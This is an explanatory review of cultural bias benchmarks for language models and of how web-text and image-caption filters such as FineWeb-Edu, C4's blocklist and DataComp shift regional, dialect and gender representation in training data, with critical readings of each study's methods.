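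Each item has a short conversation and two possible replies, one of which relies on an unstated stereotype. In one, a student named Toshiki Sato wants to know how to greet a white exchange student. The biased reply suggests a greeting in English, on the assumption that white people speak English, and the other suggests one in Japanese.

The design is adversarial, meaning the writers looked for items a model would get wrong. They showed each draft to GPT-4o and kept it if GPT-4o chose the biased reply. Otherwise they rewrote it and tried again, up to three times, and discarded it if GPT-4o still chose the unbiased reply. They presented the final 152 items under four sets of instructions and in both orders.

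Nine models chose the unbiased reply 23% of the time on average, ranging from 13% to 33%, while guessing would give 50%. Five other native speakers scored 91%. On three tests adapted from English, the same models typically scored between 50% and just over 80%. Shiotani and colleagues call all nine "Japanese LLMs", though three are versions of Qwen2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The selection of items explains a large part of the low score. The writers threw out everything that GPT-4o got right, so GPT-4o would score close to zero on what remained. Other models are trained on similar text and tend to make similar mistakes, so they score below 50% too. In the first draft of the exchange-student item, the Japanese greeting included the reason that it would help the newcomer remember Sato's name. The writer deleted this reason without changing the stereotype, and GPT-4o switched to the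 English greeting. It may simply have chosen the reply that looked more helpful. In the team's comparison, other models were also less accurate after such edits.

However, the writers often did not need to revise their items. In seven of the ten categories, they averaged fewer than one revision per item, so GPT-4o must have failed on many first drafts.

The comparison with people is also flawed, because the published prompt asks models for the "more appropriate" reply, while the human volunteers were told to pick the most neutral one, free of unstated assumptions. This difference may explain some of the gap between 23% and 91%.

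The researchers had neither Japanese items that they had not screened with GPT-4o nor an adversarial version of the translated tests, so they could not separate the effect of Japanese content from the effect of adversarial selection. JUBAKU therefore shows that a model can pass the translated tests and still rely on Japanese stereotypes, but not how often this happens in ordinary conversation.

### Where there is text but no test

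Most places have no equivalent of JUBAKU. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) compared what is on the web about each region with what researchers test. They started with the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections for pretraining, and could infer a region from the web address for 25.6% of them. They then grouped samples of the text by topic and matched the topics to 14 kinds of cultural content, such as knowledge, objects and several kinds of values. They also gave 277 cultural benchmarks the same labels.

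The resulting grid has 266 cells, each combining a world region with a kind of content. Every cell has at least 50 documents, but 56 (21%) have no benchmark. The Caribbean lacks one for 11 of the 14 kinds of content, Central America for 10, Central Asia for 7 and Middle Africa for 6. Benchmarks are more often missing for values and social behaviour than for knowledge and objects, which are easier to turn into questions.

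The gaps are larger in a finer grid that pairs each language with a country, where 63.9% of cells have text but no benchmark and 7.7% have neither. No regional benchmark covers Bosnian as used in Bosnia, although the collection has 3 million documents in it. Even British English, the largest pairing, with 1.33 billion documents, has no benchmark for eight of the 14 kinds of content.

These counts use low thresholds for both documents and benchmarks. A model may learn almost nothing from fifty documents, and a single benchmark counts as coverage however poor it is. The topic labels are also unreliable. Two people who sorted the same topics agreed only modestly (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the automatic labels matched their agreed answers 22% of the time. The 21% figure is more reliable than the labels because it depends on whether a cell has enough documents.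 It did not change when Al Ghussin and colleagues repeatedly scrambled the labels to simulate errors at the observed rate.

An earlier version of the audit, which used only about 2% of the English documents, seemed to show that the Caribbean had neither text nor tests. Including all the English documents revealed Caribbean text.

### Swapping the food, or leaving the culture open

Exam questions measure a model's knowledge of a culture, but they don't show which culture it defaults to when none is specified. One way to test for this default is to replace only a name, food or place in a sentence with one from another culture and compare the model's outputs.

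Tarek Naous and others used this method in Arabic in 2024 and found that models often favoured Western items over Arab ones. Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025), in *Camellia*, extended it to nine languages: Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati. Native speakers collected 19,530 names, dishes, drinks, authors, places and sports clubs, and 2,173 passages adapted from social media posts with one item removed. In one Korean sentence, the writer is going to Korea and absolutely has to try a certain drink. The researchers measured how probable a model found each possible filling, and compared every Western item with every local one:

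bias score = pairs in which the Western item is more probable ÷ all pairs

With 50 Korean drinks and 50 Western ones, there are 2,500 pairs. If the model assigns the Western drink a higher probability in 875 of them, the score is 35%.

Only a local item makes sense in a sentence with a cultural clue, so the score should be close to zero. For Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5, Aya Expanse and Gemma 3, it was mostly between 30% and 40%. It was only slightly higher for sentences that would suit any culture, such as one about what the writer is definitely eating today, so the models made little use of the clue. But a score of 35% means they favoured the local item in 65% of pairs, so they did not prefer Western items overall. Some errors may reflect how common a word is more than culture, since a model could rate "coffee" above an obscure Korean drink in almost any sentence.

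Other tasks gave mixed results. When the models judged whether a post was positive or negative, swapping the item sometimes changed their answer. Llama and Gemma tended to misread posts with Western items as negative, and Qwen often linked Asian items with positive feelings. When the models had to find the item in a longer passage, they were usually more accurate with local items than with Western ones, though Llama and Qwen did better with Western items in Vietnamese and Urdu. Qwen was best at choosing suitable local items in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Naous and colleagues suspect that it had more relevant training text, but its developer has not disclosed the data.

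*DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) uses questions with several valid answers and no single correct one. Each of its 304 questions about food, family and leisure has four options, drawn from four of 12 cultures. When the prompt names no country, an unbiased model would give each culture about 8.3% of its choices. Six models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, gave the UK 18.2% and the US 17.0% on average, but Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria only 3.0% each.

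This default may partly reflect the language of the test. All the questions are in English, and a model could reasonably guess that someone writing in English is British or American. A language model also rewrote the questions to remove references to countries, which may have left some options sounding more natural than others. The even split is also a debatable standard, since the 12 cultures include both Indonesia and West Java, one of its provinces.

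The models did better when the prompt stated where the user lives, picking that culture's option 43% to 57% of the time. When the prompt also asked for a familiar local choice, they picked it 50% to 66% of the time, but only 41% for Northern Nigeria.

Arora and colleagues conclude that prompts naming a culture widen the gap between well-represented and poorly represented cultures, from 10–12 points to 15–19. This is doubtful because the first gap compares shares that add up to 100% across 12 cultures, while the second appears to compare how often the models picked the named culture's option from the four available. On the second scale, the first gap would be about 30 points, and the models would have picked the Northern Nigerian option about 9% of the time before the prompt named the region. The prompts would then have narrowed the gap, though it remained large.

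### Testing knowledge of the past

As with other exams, a model's score on a history exam can depend on where the questions come from. GPT-4 Turbo answered 95.8% of MMLU's high-school world history questions correctly. In *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues built a test from Seshat, a databank on more than 600 past societies, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 46.0% on it.

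Seshat's researchers record whether each society had certain features, such as writing, a particular weapon or a legal code, and cite scholarship for each entry. The test turns about 36,000 of these entries into questions. A model must classify a feature as present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent in a given society and period. "Inferred" means historians have only indirect evidence. Hauser and colleagues used balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the four kinds of answer, so always giving the most common answer scores 25%, the same as guessing. Seven models tested in August 2024 scored between 33.6% and 46.0%.

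The scores vary moderately by region:

| Region | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latin America | 49.2% | 49.4% | 43.3% |
| Central and South Asia | 46.7% | 45.3% | 41.5% |
| North America | 46.3% | 45.2% | 43.4% |
| North Africa and West Asia | 46.1% | 43.8% | 40.4% |
| East and Southeast Asia | 44.7% | 44.1% | 39.0% |
| Europe | 44.4% | 43.4% | 41.0% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 42.6% | 40.8% | 35.8% |
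| Oceania | 38.0% | 40.5% | 37.3% |

The low scores for Oceania and Sub-Saharan Africa fit the idea that models know less about places with less written history. Europe's score does not, because all three models score lower on Europe than on Latin America. Non-Western content therefore cannot be the main reason for the fall from 95.8% to 46.0%, most of which must come from the specialist questions and the distinction between evidence and inference. The North American score is a poor measure of what models know about the United States, because Seshat concentrates on societies that existed before colonisation.

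Accuracy was generally lower for later periods. GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.3% on 8000 to 6000 BCE, 45.1% on the last five centuries BCE and 38.7% on 1500 to 2000 CE. GPT-4o scored highest on 2000 to 1500 BCE, at 48.9%, and fell to 39.7% on the latest period. Hauser and colleagues suggest that models handle the limited knowledge of early societies well but not the complexity of later ones. Seshat has far fewer entries for the earliest periods, so those scores are less certain.

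The answer key is itself biased, since Seshat draws mostly on scholarship in English. A model that had learned a different view from Chinese or Arabic historians could lose marks. The scores are also old. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page, part of a database of test results, lists only the original seven models.

Newer models do much better on a national exam. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the history papers from Poland's 2023 to 2025 school-leaving exams, in Polish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while human candidates averaged 44.1%. These two models did about as well on Polish history as on world history. The other six scored between 2.3 and 10.8 points lower on Polish history. Grok 4 scored 97.6% on world history but 91.7% on Polish history, which put it behind GPT-5.4. The models varied most on the twentieth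 century, especially the communist period.

This is the best evidence in this group that a national gap can nearly disappear in the strongest models, at least for a country with plenty of text online. The exam papers and official answers are online, so the models may have seen them in training. Trzoss and colleagues doubt that memorization explains the results, because scores varied little between years. The exam also has a weakness as a test of historical thinking. Some essay questions called for an argument against a given thesis, but essays that wrongly agreed with it scored 14.68 out of 15 on average, compared with 14.69 for the rest.

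Models still show gaps on harder tests. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) uses 400 expert questions about the Chinese imperial examination system across eight dynasties, and even the best of 18 models struggled with them. In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, Hutchinson (2026) compared five history benchmarks and found that performance falls sharply from Western to global topics and from multiple-choice to open questions. The benchmarks differ in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop is due to geography.

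All these tests assume that historians agree on the answer. *Preserving Historical Truth* instead covers 500 contested events in 45 countries and pairs a factual account of each with a revisionist one, which distorts or leaves out established facts. Medium-sized models gave revisionist answers at rates that varied with the model, the country and the way the user asked.

### Is culture a set of facts?

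Many of these tests treat a culture as a list of things to know. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) objects that this turns something people do together and keep changing into a set of stereotypes, which is the same objection critics make to survey matching. The paper suggests that much of this work is really localisation, which means fitting a product to a particular group of users, and that developers should do it with those users.

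CulturalBench, a test with 1,696 human-written questions about 45 regions, asks what utensils the Chinese usually use. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) points out that models struggle with questions like this because several answers are correct, and the question itself invites a generalisation about more than a billion people. Having local writers does not automatically solve this problem. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) summarises a survey of 105 cultural benchmarks, which found that they concentrate on majority populations, dominant languages and whole nations. For example, a test by writers from Tokyo could neglect Okinawa much as an American test neglects Japan.

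Test designers defend factual questions partly because the answers can be checked. *MSQA* (2026), a set of 1,064 questions written from local sources in 11 languages, uses closed questions for this reason but acknowledges that they miss disagreement within a culture and the tact that sensitive topics require. The models it tested often gave wrong answers with high confidence. The second reason, given in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), is that the most widely used benchmarks test academic knowledge and leave out everyday knowledge.

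The second reply is to test whether a model can apply cultural knowledge. *CulturALL* (2026) describes a recent shift from testing isolated facts to testing realistic situations. *CCBENCH* (2026) tests health advice in conversations that only hint at the user's cultural norms. Five leading models did very badly in the Afghan version, where they had trouble turning even direct cultural cues into suitable advice.

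The objection is strongest against high scores. A model can give the correct date of a fast and still give useless advice to a diabetic user who is keeping it. Low scores are harder to dismiss, because a model that has no information about the fast cannot take it into account. Questions based on realistic situations come closer to what users need, but the answer key is again a problem, because someone has to decide which advice suits an Afghan patient, and Afghans may disagree.

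## What web text filters remove

A model may do badly on questions about a place because a filter discarded the text it could have learned from. Most commercial developers keep their filters secret, so the best-documented ones belong to open datasets. Three of these datasets come from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data: FineWeb (English), FineWeb-Edu (the part of FineWeb that a classifier rates as educational) and FineWeb2 (other languages).

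### From a crawl to FineWeb

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe each step of their filtering. They started with 96 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected since 2007. Software extracted the main text of each page and dropped most of the menus. A blocklist of web addresses removed adult sites. A small classifier then scored how likely each page was to be in English, and the team kept pages that scored at least 0.65 out of 1. Rules developed for the Gopher language model removed pages with too much repetition or too few common English words.

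The team next removed duplicates, using software that compared pages by their five-word sequences, grouped those at least about 75% alike, and kept one page from each group. At first they did this across all the snapshots, starting with the newest, which deleted up to 90% of the oldest ones. When they trained separate models on the kept and deleted text from a 2013 snapshot, the tenth they had kept was worse, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. They therefore deduplicated each snapshot separately, so FineWeb can contain dozens of copies of a page that stayed online for ten years but only one of a page that soon vanished.

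The last rules concern punctuation, repeated lines and line length. C4, an older dataset, dropped every line that did not end in a punctuation mark. On FineWeb's data, that rule removed about 30% of the text, which Penedo and colleagues considered too much. They instead removed a page if no more than 12% of its lines ended in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters were in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines were shorter than 30 characters. A page of song lyrics could easily be removed under these rules. Together, the three rules removed about 22% of the text and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

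| After this step | Text left (trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words) |
| --- | --- |
| Adult-site blocklist, English threshold, Gopher rules | 36 |
| Deduplication within each snapshot | 20 |
| Rules on punctuation, repetition and line length (FineWeb) | 15 |
| Educational score of at least 3 (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 |

The team chose most of these steps by comparing more than 70 small models on eight English benchmarks. These included MMLU, but none measured cultural balance.

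### Pages that count as educational

The FineWeb-Edu filter selects pages by content as well as form. The team had Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. They told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour research abstracts. They then trained a small classifier to predict these ratings and ran it on all of FineWeb, keeping about 9% of the text.

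Filtering FineWeb to produce FineWeb-Edu raised the share of pages about education and about history, culture and politics. It lowered the share about business and law, entertainment, and places and travel. An essay on the history of Lagos would probably have a better chance of passing the filter than a review of a new Nigerian film, although film reviews contain a good deal of information about how people live now.

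A page's style can also affect whether it passes a filter. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rewriting a page in Wikipedia's style can raise its score enough to pass. A well-informed page in a chatty style may therefore fail.

The pass rate also depends on when Common Crawl copied the page. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), an average of 8.3% of the FineWeb text collected before 2022 scores at least 3, compared with 9.7% of the text collected since. More than a fifth of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from sites that had blocked Common Crawl by August 2025, so applying the same filter to a new crawl would produce a different dataset.

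### One pipeline for a thousand languages

About 60% of the documents that Hugging Face extracted from Common Crawl fell below the threshold for English. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) used those documents to build datasets in more than 1,000 languages.

A fixed threshold would treat these languages unequally, because a classifier is less confident about a language that has a close relative. FineWeb2 therefore sets the threshold for each language from the scores of its own pages:

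threshold = median score − one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9

If pages in one language have a median score of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the threshold is 0.85. If another language has a median of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.30, the formula gives 0.20, which the lower limit raises to 0.3. In the team's experiments, thresholds above 0.8 worked best for Arabic and Russian. A threshold of around 0.3 worked best for Swahili, and even that threshold removed almost 65% of the pages the classifier had labelled as Swahili.

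Rules about a text's form also need adjusting for each language. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) point out in *propella-1* that a rule requiring final punctuation fails in languages that don't use it, and that rules about word length make no sense for languages written without spaces. FineWeb2 sets most of its filter thresholds using statistics for each language. The team trained 207 models across nine languages to choose how to derive those thresholds.

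Many languages have little text to filter. FineWeb2 has 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 70% of them more than half the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model trained on such a collection might learn the language's grammar but would learn little about its speakers' lives. The FineWeb2 paper also acknowledges that cultural alignment was not considered when choosing its tests, which do not measure bias or diversity.

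### How keep rates change a region's share

A filter with no rule about culture can still change the cultural balance of a dataset if pages from different regions pass it at different rates.

Suppose a crawl contains a million English pages, 900,000 from Region A and 100,000 from Region B. A filter keeps 40% of A's pages and 20% of B's, which leaves 360,000 and 20,000. B's share has fallen from 10% to 5.3%. If a second filter has the same keep rates, 144,000 and 4,000 pages remain, and B's share is 2.7%. In general:

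B's new share = (B's old share × B's keep rate) ÷ (A's old share × A's keep rate + B's old share × B's keep rate)

A filter affects two regions' shares of the data only through the ratio between their keep rates. If it keeps 5% of the pages from both, their shares don't change. Comparing removal rates can therefore be misleading. A filter that removes 2% of region A's pages and 4% of region B's is twice as likely to remove a page from B, but it only reduces B's share from 10% to 9.8%.

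In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) measured actual removal rates by region. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used those pages to work out where the owners were, and ran ten common filters on another page from each site. Gopher's rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. In the example above, these rates would reduce B's share from 10% to 9.4%. One language classifier, at a setting that removed only about 5% of all pages, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe.

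Several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. This was partly because 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were in a cluster about products and equipment, which most filters scored poorly. But all four language classifiers still gave Asian pages the lowest scores after the researchers accounted for topic and length. Some pages mixed English with another language, and the classifiers also mistook English text for non-English when it contained foreign names. The researchers found no significant link between a country's scores and its gross domestic product.

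Lucy and colleagues probably underestimate the effect of language filters because they included only pages that one classifier had already rated as more likely than not to be English. They also tested each filter separately, while real pipelines apply several in a row. The map of web text by region in *FineWeb-CLaR* is similarly limited to documents that passed FineWeb's filters.

### The first audits

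In about 2021, researchers began to measure which groups filtering disadvantages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap et al., 2021) examined C4, a dataset used to train some of the largest English models of the time. C4's makers had deleted every document containing any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep those words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

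Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the dataset without the blocklist and compared the two versions. The blocklist had removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, presumably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. When they grouped 100,000 of the deleted documents by subject, only 31% were in largely sexual clusters. Others were about medicine, law or politics.

They then used a statistical model to estimate the dialect of each document. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. At these rates, it cut the amount of African American English relative to white-aligned English by about 38%. African American English was already very rare, though, and made up only 0.07% of the final dataset. The dialect model was trained on tweets, so its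 labels for longer web pages are uncertain.

The blocklist was also especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation. The researchers read a sample of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of these documents were therefore the kind the blocklist was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

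The audit also examined where websites are hosted, a rough guide to where their authors live. The United States hosted 51.3% of the pages. Nigeria, which has tens of millions of English speakers, hosted 0.03% as many pages as the United States, so the crawl contained little Nigerian text for a filter to remove.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) studied the filter OpenAI used to select web text for GPT-3. OpenAI had trained the filter to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. The researchers built a copy from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles scored higher if the school was large, urban, or in an area with expensive homes and many college graduates.

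Each effect was modest. Doubling the median home value was associated with a one percentage point increase in the average score, as was quadrupling the size of the school. Together, the measured factors explained about 14% of the variation between schools. Subject mattered much more, with opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring about 35 points higher than those about food.

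The filter's scores also had little relation to other measures of quality. News sites with good and bad records for accuracy got similar scores. For essays from an English proficiency exam, the question the student answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's grade did. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

Neither audit trained a model on the filtered text, and Gururangan and colleagues compared only Americans with one another. Extending their result to other countries would require a similar collection of writing from, say, Indian schools.

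### Harm filters and the people they remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and datasets to find out how developers keep harmful text out of pretraining. They identified eight approaches:

- using only trusted sources, such as Wikipedia
- choosing pages by a simple signal, such as upvotes on Reddit
- keeping pages that resemble trusted sources
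- removing text that a toxicity classifier flags
- removing text that contains listed words
- blocking web addresses
- involving people in the selection
- applying an internal safety policy

Early models such as BERT had no harm filter. Later developers built filters and often published them, but recent reports usually describe them only in general terms. The reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 don't mention any filtering approach. Stranisci and Hardmeier describe a shift in interest from filtering training data to correcting models after training.

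They then tested seven filters on five samples of English pages from an August 2024 crawl, each with about 103,000 documents. Software found people's names in the text and matched them to a database of 10.8 million people drawn mainly from Wikidata, a public store of facts linked to Wikipedia. This gave an average of about 128,000 mentions per sample. The researchers sorted the people by gender and by whether their origin was Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

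| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
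| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that removing harmful text makes vulnerable groups even less visible, and that women always lose the most. Western women lost the most under four of the five harm filters, and post-colonial women lost the most under the fifth. But some gaps are tiny. For Perspective, the difference between Western women and Western men is about four mentions per sample.

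The effect on the overall balance is also small. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the C4 word list, the harshest of the five, was applied. The share of post-colonial people rose slightly, from 16.1% to 16.2%. The study is good evidence that harm filters remove mentions of women at a higher rate, but its evidence about cultural origin is mixed.

The two similarity-based filters removed far more text, and they removed men at a higher rate than women. The Reddit-based filter raised women's share to 24.7%. But neither filter is good at removing harmful text. The Wikipedia-based one removed about 15% of all sentences but kept more than 90% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful.

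Which people a filter removes depends on the kind of harm it targets. The C4 list mostly matched sexual words, and the most frequently removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that such removals are not necessarily bad. The HateBase list targets hate speech, but its five most frequent matches included "slave", "blacks" and "married to". A filter that deletes sentences containing "slave" will delete some of the history of slavery along with abusive text.

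The method counts only people famous enough to have an entry in the database, which has more men than women and more Westerners than others. It doesn't count mentions of whole communities, so a filter could remove every page about the Ainu as a people without changing the table.

### American spelling at every stage

In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British spelling and vocabulary variants and counted them in six pretraining datasets. American forms were more common in all six. The American share of spellings ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in BookCorpus, a collection of books, and was 75% in C4. For vocabulary, the American share ranged from 61% to 75%.

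They also checked 21 public post-training datasets, with 11.6 million examples in total. American forms were more common in every one, with shares from 65% to 90%, and 76% overall. Among categories of data, the share was highest, at 87%, in one of those that teach a model which answers are safe.

American English has the same advantage inside the models. Tokenizers, which split text into pieces before a model processes it, generally split American forms into fewer pieces than British ones. In otherwise identical text, American forms were also easier to predict than British ones for all ten models that Nayeem and Rafiei tested. When asked to write in English, models mostly used American forms. Asking for British English made them use more British forms but did not reliably remove the American default.

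This audit cannot attribute the American default to filtering, because Nayeem and Rafiei did not compare the datasets with the unfiltered web, where American English may be just as dominant. Their pairs also include *-ize* and *-ise* endings, although some British publishers prefer *-ize*. An even split between American and British English is also only one possible standard. Users in Lagos or Delhi, where schools teach British conventions, have a better claim to a model that follows spelling instructions than to a dataset that is half British.

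### Does the recipe change the model?

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a controlled study that compares 25 one-billion-parameter models from DataDecide, an open project. The models' training data varies in its source, how strictly it was filtered, and its proportions of two large datasets, Dolma and DCLM-Baseline.

The study measures social stereotypes, not cultural knowledge or values. Its two tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, contain pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model favours the stereotype, so 50% means no overall preference.

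The recipes made little consistent difference. Models trained only on Dolma or only on DCLM-Baseline scored 61.0% and 61.9% on StereoSet, while a mixture that was three-quarters DCLM-Baseline scored 63.5%. Keeping only the top tenth of documents ranked by a quality classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one source collection and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Removing Reddit from Dolma brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions.

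Some of these differences may be due to chance. A random seed determines a model's starting values and the order in which it sees the training text. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of Pythia, a smaller model with 410 million parameters, trained on the same data with different seeds. The versions' overall CrowS-Pairs scores differed by up to 3.9 points, more than the largest filtering effect above. Their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.4 points. The seed might matter less in the larger DataDecide models, but the comparison of recipes used only one seed for each, so it cannot separate a small effect of the data from chance.

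The study has firmer evidence that the training text as a whole matters. In OLMo 2 1B, an open model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterwards. The preference was stronger when the stereotyped words appeared together more often in the training data. Yahia and colleagues infer that developers need to tackle these stereotypes during pretraining. If so, choosing among the usual filters would probably not be enough, since the 25 recipes produced broadly similar results.

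The FineWeb experiments come closer to measuring a cultural effect. Penedo and colleagues trained identical models on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu and measured how well each predicted text from various sources. The FineWeb-Edu model was better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers. The FineWeb model was generally better at predicting tweets in African American English, text from Reddit, and text from forums known for abuse, such as 4chan. This is direct evidence that an educational filter can make a model less familiar with a dialect, but it does not show that the model would give speakers of the dialect worse answers.

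### The case for filtering

Much of the raw web is advertising, menus and lists of keywords, and training on it wastes computing power. With the same amount of training text, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU and the FineWeb model 33%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%. The FineWeb-Edu model needed 38 billion tokens to reach 33.6% on MMLU, while a model trained on Matrix, the next-best open dataset on that test, needed 300 billion. These savings matter most to teams with little money, including those building models for smaller languages.

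The gain depends on the benchmark. MMLU and ARC test the schoolbook knowledge that the filter selects, so scores on them are bound to favor it. The advantage may also shrink with scale, since the unfiltered collection eventually performed better in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*.

Filtering can also help the languages that critics worry about. In the FineWeb2 project, text labelled as a small language was often in a larger related language, which sometimes made up more than 90% of the text under that label. Penedo and colleagues removed these pages using lists of words that are common in the small language but rare in others. For some languages, this raised the share of correctly labelled text by almost 30%. Models trained on FineWeb2 also did better than those trained on earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages, though datasets that specialists had built for a single language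 sometimes produced better models than FineWeb2.

The safety argument for filtering is that a model is less likely to reproduce abuse or pornography that was rare in its training data. Word lists and toxicity classifiers remove such text, but different filters flag different sentences. Of the sentences that FastText flagged in Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, profanity-check flagged only 36%. Stranisci and Hardmeier also cite earlier work in which models trained without toxic text were worse at recognising it, which is a drawback for companies that want to use them for moderation.

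Developers can also use filters that discard less text. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent datasets relying on a single quality classifier discard around 90% of the text. The method it introduces combines several measures and adjusts some limits by subject, so that a medical page isn't removed just for being hard to read. It kept about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens and raised the average score on 11 benchmarks by 2.7 points.

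Idahl and colleagues replace the single score with 18 labels, including the regions and countries a document is about. A developer could use these labels to calculate what share of the documents about each region a filter would keep, and relax the filter where it removes too much. The researchers have labelled more than three billion documents, but so far only in English and 14 other European languages.

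## English-only image collections and the benchmark that favoured them

Researchers have studied how keeping only pictures with English captions affects image models. They trained models on the data with and without this filter, then gave each model a cultural test. Studies of text filters rarely take both steps.

### Learning from captioned pictures

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them on the web. One half of the model turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other half turns a caption into a list of the same length. Contrastive training adjusts both halves so that a picture's list is similar to its own caption's list and different from those of other captions. Developers often reuse the picture half to process images in chatbots.

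SigLIP, a later Google model of the same kind, scores every pairing of a picture with a caption separately:

loss for a matching pair = log(1 + e^(b − t × similarity))

loss for a mismatched pair = log(1 + e^(t × similarity − b))

Similarity runs from −1 to 1, and the model learns the values of t and b. With t at 10 and b at 5, for example, a picture and a caption with a similarity of 0.8 add about 0.05 to the loss if they belong together and 3.05 if they don't. Training lowers the total loss by making matching pairs more similar and mismatched pairs less similar. With 16,000 pairs per training step, a typical number, the model compares 16,000 correct pairings with about 256 million wrong ones.

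A model trained this way can classify pictures without further training. To test this on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a researcher writes a short English caption for each category, such as "a photo of a teapot". Zero-shot accuracy is how often the right caption is the one most similar to the picture. In COCO, the other standard test, the model must find the right caption for a photograph and the right photograph for a caption. Most of the pictures in both tests come from a few Western countries. CLIP, SigLIP and many similar models learned only from English captions.

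### A contest to find the best filter

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced a competition in choosing training data. In its main track, entrants select from the same pool of up to 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl. They then train a CLIP model on their selection, using the organisers' fixed code and computing budget, and test it on 38 tasks.

The organisers ran more than 300 experiments. In those that used a pool of 1.28 billion pairs, a model trained on the whole pool scored 45.9% on ImageNet. Keeping only English captions, and dropping very short captions and small or oddly shaped images, raised this to 51.6%. Another filter kept English-captioned pictures that resembled ImageNet's. Software sorted the pictures into 100,000 groups by appearance and kept only the groups that were the closest match for at least one ImageNet training picture. The model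 trained on these pictures scored 57.2%. The best filter also required a pair to be among the 30% whose picture and text matched best, as measured by OpenAI's CLIP, and the resulting model scored 63.1%.

The best filter kept 1.4 billion pairs from the full pool and raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.3% to 79.2%. This was 3.7 points higher than OpenAI's CLIP with the same amount of compute.

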